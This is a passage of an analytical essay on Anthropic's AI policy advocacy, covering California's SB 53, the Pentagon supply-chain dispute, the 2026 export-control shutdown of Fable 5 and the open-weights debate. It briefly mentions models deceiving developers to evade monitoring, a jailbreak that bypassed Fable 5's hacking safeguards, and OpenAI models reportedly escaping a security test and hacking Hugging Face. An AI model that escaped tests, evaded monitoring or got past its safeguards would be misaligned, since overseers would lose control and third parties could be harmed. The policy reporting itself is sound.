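After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its three leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

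SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

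A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. Most duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about their models, such as their intended uses. The revenue test partly addresses Ball's worry about fixed computing thresholds.

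All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. No harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. Developers may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns.

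The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm at the revenue threshold. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions in early September to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

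### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after those cuts. It said the law would formalise what it and other leading labs already did. It feared that without a law, competition might push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said Anthropic had grown quickly while testing its models this way, so other large companies could do the same.

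In several respects SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator | Created a Board of Frontier Models | Used existing state offices |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Set detailed requirements | Listed topics but set no standards |
| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
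| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Included contractors | Protected safety employees only |
| No duty on cloud providers to check customers | Kept the duty | Had no such duty |
| Quality of the plan affects liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No |

The last row is the most awkward for Anthropic. In August 2024, Amodei called incentives to make safety plans effective an essential part of any framework. He warned that with transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 penalises companies that break their own plans but does little to stop them from writing weak ones. Anthropic did not mention liability when it endorsed the bill.

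Anthropic did ask for stricter rules in other ways. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, and it warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. In July 2024 it had asked for less exact testing requirements and opposed giving the state new rule-making powers. The change was at least consistent with Amodei's statement to Newsom in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense within two or three years.

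No other frontier lab appeared on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents of SB 53. OpenAI had sent comments without opposing the bill, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Most of the arguments came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet, which has Anthropic as a member, opposed it unless legislators amended it. TechNet and two allied groups complained that the revenue threshold would exempt small developers with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. This was the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 would burden small companies.

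Newsom signed SB 53 even though it also applied only to the largest models and put most of its duties on even fewer companies. The size threshold was therefore probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. SB 53's lighter duties and penalties probably mattered more, as did the support of a working group he had appointed.

### Silence, conditions, endorsement and authorship

Staying silent had the fewest drawbacks. Google took no registered position on SB 53, and trade associations raised the industry's objections, so no single lab had to defend them. A silent company gives up some influence over a bill's text and earns no reputation for wanting regulation, but neither seems to have hurt Google. Silence would have been harder for Anthropic because it had warned of catastrophic risks for years, and people would have asked why it had nothing to say about the bill.

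Anthropic had the most influence over a bill when its support was conditional. It could ask for specific changes because Wiener wanted at least one frontier lab on his side. But it lost the trust of some safety advocates, who saw it negotiate a weaker version of a bill they wanted and then not ask the governor to sign it. The conditions also won little goodwill from opponents, who kept fighting the amended version. Menlo Ventures' estimates show Anthropic's share of the enterprise market doubling that year, so customers do not seem to have cared.

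Endorsing SB 53 cost Anthropic little in compliance, because it already did most of what the law required. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as putting into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the logic of costly signals, the endorsement is only moderate evidence of sincerity, since any of those companies could have complied about as easily. But none of the others endorsed the bill, which suggests that they expected other drawbacks, perhaps encouraging more state laws or annoying a federal government that disliked such laws. The endorsement did hurt Anthropic politically, as the White House's attacks that autumn showed.

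A company that writes legislation itself has the most control over the contents but can't blame anyone else for the flaws. Anthropic came close to doing this in July 2024, when it proposed a different enforcement system for Wiener's bill, but Wiener still decided what to accept. He also took responsibility for what SB 53 left out, so Anthropic could support the bill while listing its shortcomings. Anthropic gave up that protection in 2026 when it circulated its own federal draft, which reused SB 53's thresholds. Lansing took the draft as a sign that Anthropic did not want to lose control of regulation. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion that year over its measure on children's safety.

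## Political retaliation against Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Fifteen days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed, a White House adviser accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Within nine months, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk, and the Commerce Department had forced it to switch off its two best models. Anthropic had also refused a term in a military contract and released a model that officials wanted it to hold back. There is much clearer evidence of those two disputes than of punishment for seeking regulation, although the sequence of events suggests it.

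### Jack Clark's essay and the White House reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay on 13 October 2025 about his optimism and fear over AI. He recalled being afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then switching on the light and seeing clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, the light shows a real creature that nobody fully understands. He urged the public to force companies like his to share what they know about AI's effects on jobs, mental health and safety.

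David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

The second claim is hard to support. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and that law requires almost nothing of start-ups. Sacks had a stronger case in linking fear to regulation, since Clark's essay openly used fear to argue for regulation. But Clark was asking for disclosure, which does far less to keep competitors out than a licensing requirement would.

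In his reply on 21 October, Dario Amodei stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, citing the company's defence work and its support for much of Trump's AI plan. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. That reasoning doesn't apply to start-ups that compete with Anthropic by training their own models. A rule for model developers could hurt them without affecting start-ups that build apps on Claude.

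Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI director, had defended Anthropic a day earlier as "one of the good guys". Hoffman was also a major Democratic donor, and Sacks responded by attacking him for funding efforts against Trump. Hoffman's defence gave Sacks another reason to treat Anthropic as a partisan opponent, after the company had hired former Biden officials and Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024. The later hostility is hard to interpret because an official could dislike Anthropic for its politics without caring much about its views on AI law.

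Sacks's accusation had no immediate official consequence for Anthropic. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which set back the company's policy goals but did not single out its business.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Opponents of state AI laws had started raising money before Sacks spoke. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, backed by more than $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million of the $50.8 million it had raised by January, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Joe Lonsdale. The group promised to support candidates of either party who wanted a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS described as an industry euphemism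 for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

Anthropic responded on 12 February 2026 by pledging $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year. Public First Action is linked to three super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. It doesn't have to name its donors, and by April it had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei later gave $1 million of his own money to the bipartisan super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million.

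The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring safety rules spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The spending against Bores may have hurt him, but he had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so spending alone can't explain the result. The fight may still discourage other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate politicians into staying quiet on AI safety.

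By the November election, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future did better, with 41 of 48 elected, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats, often people who had done little on AI.

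Its network did worse with riskier choices. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported the defeat of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network had spent more than $4 million on her. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That reads too much into them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), and both networks had largely stopped supporting individual candidates directly by the general election.

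Private donors paid for all of this, so it was not retaliation in the strict sense. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not provoke it either, since Leading the Future launched at least two weeks before the endorsement and would have opposed Bores and Wiener anyway. The $20 million is better understood as money Anthropic chose to spend on influence. It is also weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because companies and investors on the other side spent similar sums to get the opposite laws.

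### The Pentagon's demand

The gift to Public First Action came twelve days before the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The dispute behind the ultimatum was already several months old, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out its history.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

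That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the military would be calling Anthropic a danger in one case and claiming to need its product in the other.

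Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal finding followed on 3 March.

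The official justification came in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted a say in operational decisions, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. He did not list the company's support for AI legislation as a reason.

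### What the courts decided about motive

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on defence procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
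| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation, even without malice |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought a refused contract term could not explain such a harsh response. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised its work, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which he would have been unlikely to write if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any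 comparable AI model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

The appeals court also relied on timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon never acted against it in 2024 or 2025. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as poor evidence of motive because the post containing them also complained about the contract.

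Lin and Katsas disagreed partly because they applied different legal tests. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, and once she found that it was, the government had to prove it would have done the same anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. When officials have mixed motives, the side that carries the burden of proof is likely to lose. The case for the government rests only partly on motive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

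Lin found that Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons was protected speech. Even she did not find that Anthropic suffered for seeking AI regulation, and a company could have had the same argument with the Pentagon without endorsing a bill.

There are a few signs that policy advocacy mattered too. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo on 27 February that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation and partly because it had not supported Trump, but he was an angry party to the dispute. Hegseth's post mocked the company's "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has long funded AI safety work, which suggests he disliked the outlook behind Anthropic's calls for regulation. The designation also came only about two weeks after the gift to Public First Action.

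Katsas's timeline is stronger evidence than any of these. In the months when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Sacks attacked the company, the Pentagon was trying to buy more from it. That makes it very unlikely that advocacy alone would have led to the designation, though advocacy could still have made the punishment worse. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would choose another supplier, but not why the housing finance regulator and the State Department had to drop Claude as well. Perhaps a company with better relations with the White House could have refused the same term and lost only the contract, but no other frontier company is known to have refused it.

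OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI had asked for licensing in 2023, so a past call for regulation did not disqualify a supplier. The two companies are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI reached terms with the Pentagon and its president was a large donor to Republicans.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least a hundred times its $20 million political gift. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, so Anthropic did not lose most of that money, but it still had to describe these events in its prospectus.

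The September ruling brought back part of the risk to Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Lin's ruling for Anthropic still stands but covers only the first designation. Under the second, contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in federal work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The law firm also notes that the appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's stated concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, as though disagreement were a security risk. If that reasoning survives, officials can use a supplier's public arguments for limits on AI as evidence against it.

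Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the 2018 law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The June export controls

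The administration kept working with Anthropic while it fought the company in court. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get access. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was an unpublished letter that required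 an export licence for each model, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found one that made Fable 5 perform hacking-related tasks it was supposed to refuse. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its researchers had no obvious motive to hurt Anthropic.

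Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same, and that a rule recalling every model with such a weakness would stop all new releases. More than a hundred security experts supported the company in an open letter. But officials were also reacting to how Anthropic had treated them. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites one who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Semafor also reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns about the safeguards.

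The security explanation is more convincing here than it was for the supply-chain designation. Officials had a specific report from a credible source, they had asked Anthropic to hold back first, and they lifted the order once it agreed to cooperate. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was trivial, the order was an overreaction, and officials who distrusted the company may have been quicker to overreact. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to say whether officials were concerned about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was very critical of the administration but said another administration might have done something similar.

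Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts that, days before the order, Amodei published an open letter asking for a government power to block unsafe models. The order granted that request, so it seems an unlikely way to punish him for making it. Anthropic's warnings probably mattered more than its policy proposals. In April, the company had said publicly that a model of this class was too dangerous to release freely, and officials who believed that had good reason to be alarmed when someone reported a hole in the safeguards two months later.

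The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and on releases of future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

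The shutdown also alarmed foreign governments whose economies rely on American models. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could switch models off overnight, American AI companies would suffer too.

### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days beforehand. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. It would design the scheme with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. The order called the scheme voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence.

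Critics cite two releases as evidence that the US now licenses AI models in practice. Anthropic released Fable 5 against officials' wishes, and within days the government had forced it off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic was the first example of a general policy rather than a special case. OpenAI waited until 8 July for approval to launch more widely. No law required it to wait, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's model off the market.

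This scheme has neither the published tests nor the agency created by Congress that Altman proposed in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The government finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

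Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a basis in statute. That may be right, but a company has to sue first, and a lawsuit can take months while frontier models keep improving. Anthropic obeyed the June letter and negotiated, which brought its model back in less than three weeks.

When the government reviews AI models in secret, retaliation is easier to carry out and harder to detect. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but distinguishes a process that has published thresholds and deadlines from one that relies on officials' discretion, where relationships and politics decide too much. A company that needs officials' goodwill for every release has a reason to keep quiet about a bill the White House dislikes. If approval comes late, the company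 also can't easily prove that its criticism was the cause.

### Anthropic and OpenAI under the same policy

Officials stopped both companies from releasing a model freely that summer, but in different ways.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials first asked | Pause the release | Start with a limited preview |
| Response | Released Fable 5 anyway | Agreed |
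| Government's next step | Export-control order | Approved a wider launch |
| Effect on customers | Lost models they were already using | Waited for a new one |
| Length of restriction | 19 days for Fable 5 | About two weeks |

OpenAI had an easier time, mainly because its restrictions began before customers depended on the model. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic did not. OpenAI also benefited from going second, since Anthropic released Fable 5 without knowing that the government would use export controls on an AI model. Officials may also have favoured OpenAI, but timing and cooperation would explain most of the difference even if they did not.

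OpenAI's objections in June show how far it had moved from Altman's licensing proposal. The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

Both companies had called for a government power to stop dangerous models, and they were the first to be subject to one. This was partly because they build the most capable models, which would be among the first to cross almost any threshold. Anthropic was more exposed because it had described the dangers in greater detail. It was also in a weak position to object, since it had publicly said that the government should be able to block a release.

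Anthropic answered that it had asked for something else. Its statement on the shutdown repeated that the government should have this power, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The distinction is real, and Anthropic had drawn it before the order, so the charge of hypocrisy is weak. But the distinction did not help the company much in June. Philip Morris had feared that Congress would rewrite its bill, but it could still have read and challenged the text. The government used the power against Anthropic through a letter that arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and the company recovered its models by accepting terms that the government had never published as rules for anyone else.

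## Anthropic's June 2026 proposals and the dispute over open-weight models

Days before the government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had described the statutory process it wanted instead. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for binding rules, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) set out the details. By late July the company was in dispute with much of its industry over open-weight models, which the framework does not mention.

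### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst ones. He thought disclosure laws such as SB 53 made sense then as a way to collect evidence, but that Mythos's skill at hacking had ended that period. He wanted government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and to keep unsafe ones out of service.

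The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test their models for these risks, publish a report at least every six months, and bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review and say whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

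Developers would have to protect their models' weights against hackers and disloyal employees, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Developers would also hire people to attempt break-ins, and would tell the government what kinds of weakness those people found.

Amodei's essay firmly supports a government power to block dangerous models, while the framework lists several ways to create one. Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the tests found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could limit the agency by requiring it to go to court first and by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. With both limits, the Commerce Department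 could not have taken Fable 5 offline by sending a letter.

Anthropic had opposed this kind of power in July 2024, when its main objection to SB 1047 was that California could punish developers for poor precautions before anyone had been hurt. Amodei explains the change by saying that the risks are clearer now, and he had told Newsom in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense later. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strict as the framework. In 2025, OpenAI had asked for protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

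### Who the rules would cover

The framework applies to a developer only if it passes two tests:

training computation > 10²⁵ operations, **and** either AI revenue > $500 million a year or AI research spending > $1 billion a year.

The first number is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had already passed it in 2024. It would exclude few serious developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour (both plausible round figures). Then

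10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million.

A well-funded start-up could pay that, so in most cases the money test determines whether a company is covered. Anthropic had raised the cutoff for that test, which exempts more small firms. In July 2025 it proposed a revenue cutoff of about $100 million for a disclosure law, according to PPC Land, a fifth of the 2026 figure.

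OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself would all qualify easily. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), which is 130 times the threshold.

### Would the rules entrench large firms?

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, claimed that only wealthy companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing. Axios likewise expected start-ups and open-source developers to have a much harder time than the big labs, which already have lawyers and security teams. This criticism applies more to some developers than to others.

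| Developer | Computing test | Money test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue | Might pass | Fails | Exempt |
| Meta, with an open-weight frontier model | Passes | Passes | Can afford testing, but might not be allowed to publish the weights |
| Large Chinese developer | Probably passes | Probably passes | Covered on paper, but hard to reach |

The framework would exempt the start-up, however large its model, so the op-ed is wrong about it. A challenger that outgrows the exemption has a stronger complaint, because a fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. A new lab could also be covered by the rules before it sold anything, if it spent $1 billion a year on research. Neither burden looks large enough to decide which companies survive, given how much training runs cost.

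Start-ups also use models that other companies build, and the exemption doesn't protect their access to those models. If Meta stopped publishing its best models because of the rules, a start-up that relied on them would have to find another supplier or pay for a closed model.

An open-weight developer's main problem is that users can remove its safeguards. A rich parent company can pay for testing, but money doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Meta and a closed competitor train equally capable models, and either model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. The test under the framework is whether a model poses a significant risk "even taking active safeguards into account". The closed company can point to filters on its own computers and to accounts it can shut, while Meta's removable safeguards would count for little. Meta's model could therefore fail where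 the competitor's passed. Open developers saw much the same difficulty in Altman's 2023 licensing proposal.

This may be the right outcome if the model is that dangerous. For an open model that could do little harm even without safeguards, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss, testing would only be an expense. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own, but the framework doesn't specify whether a parent company's revenue counts toward its subsidiary's. If it doesn't count, a rich company could avoid the framework's requirements by training its open models in a smaller subsidiary.

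The thresholds don't exempt Chinese developers. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has about $20 billion a year in cloud and AI revenue, judging by its goal of quintupling that revenue to $100 billion. DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion, according to the newsletter *AI #173*, enough to spend $1 billion a year on research. But an American agency can't stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou from publishing a model, and fines would be hard to collect. American open-weight developers would then have to follow rules that their Chinese competitors could ignore. Anthropic would have to follow them too, so the rules are a poor way for it to shut out competition unless the government also banned Chinese models.

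### The open-weights letter

By July a ban looked possible because of a Chinese model, not because of anything in Anthropic's framework. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

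Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models, meaning it had trained a model of its own on their outputs. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the prospect of sanctions. Other reports suggested that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

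On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories accepted that nobody can take back a model's weights after release. But they argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

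OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that these were the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and by 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 organisations, including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

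### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or the Chinese military. He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

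The denial fits Anthropic's published proposals. In 2024 the company had asked California to exempt most people who modify existing models. Critics could point to Amodei's earlier remark to senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", but that was a warning, not a request for a ban. The denial still leaves much of the dispute unresolved, because compulsory testing could keep a powerful open model off the market without an explicit ban. Amodei accepted that possibility when he wrote that tests should determine whether open models are too risky.

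He also said he didn't sign because he doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face first tried to respond with a closed commercial model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

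That example supports the signatories' case, at least in computer security, where a defender can patch a flaw in hours. Amodei's example was biology, where he feared that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. Both sides may be right about their own example, which would be a reason to set different rules for different capabilities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argued that regulators should look at what a model can do and which controls they can enforce, rather than at openness alone.

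### Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic's own interests

Open weights let more organisations run AI on their own machines, which makes money for Nvidia. Huang said wider use of AI could increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also disagreed directly with Anthropic over chip exports. Huang had described China as a potential $50 billion market, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, and Amodei wanted to keep powerful chips out of it.

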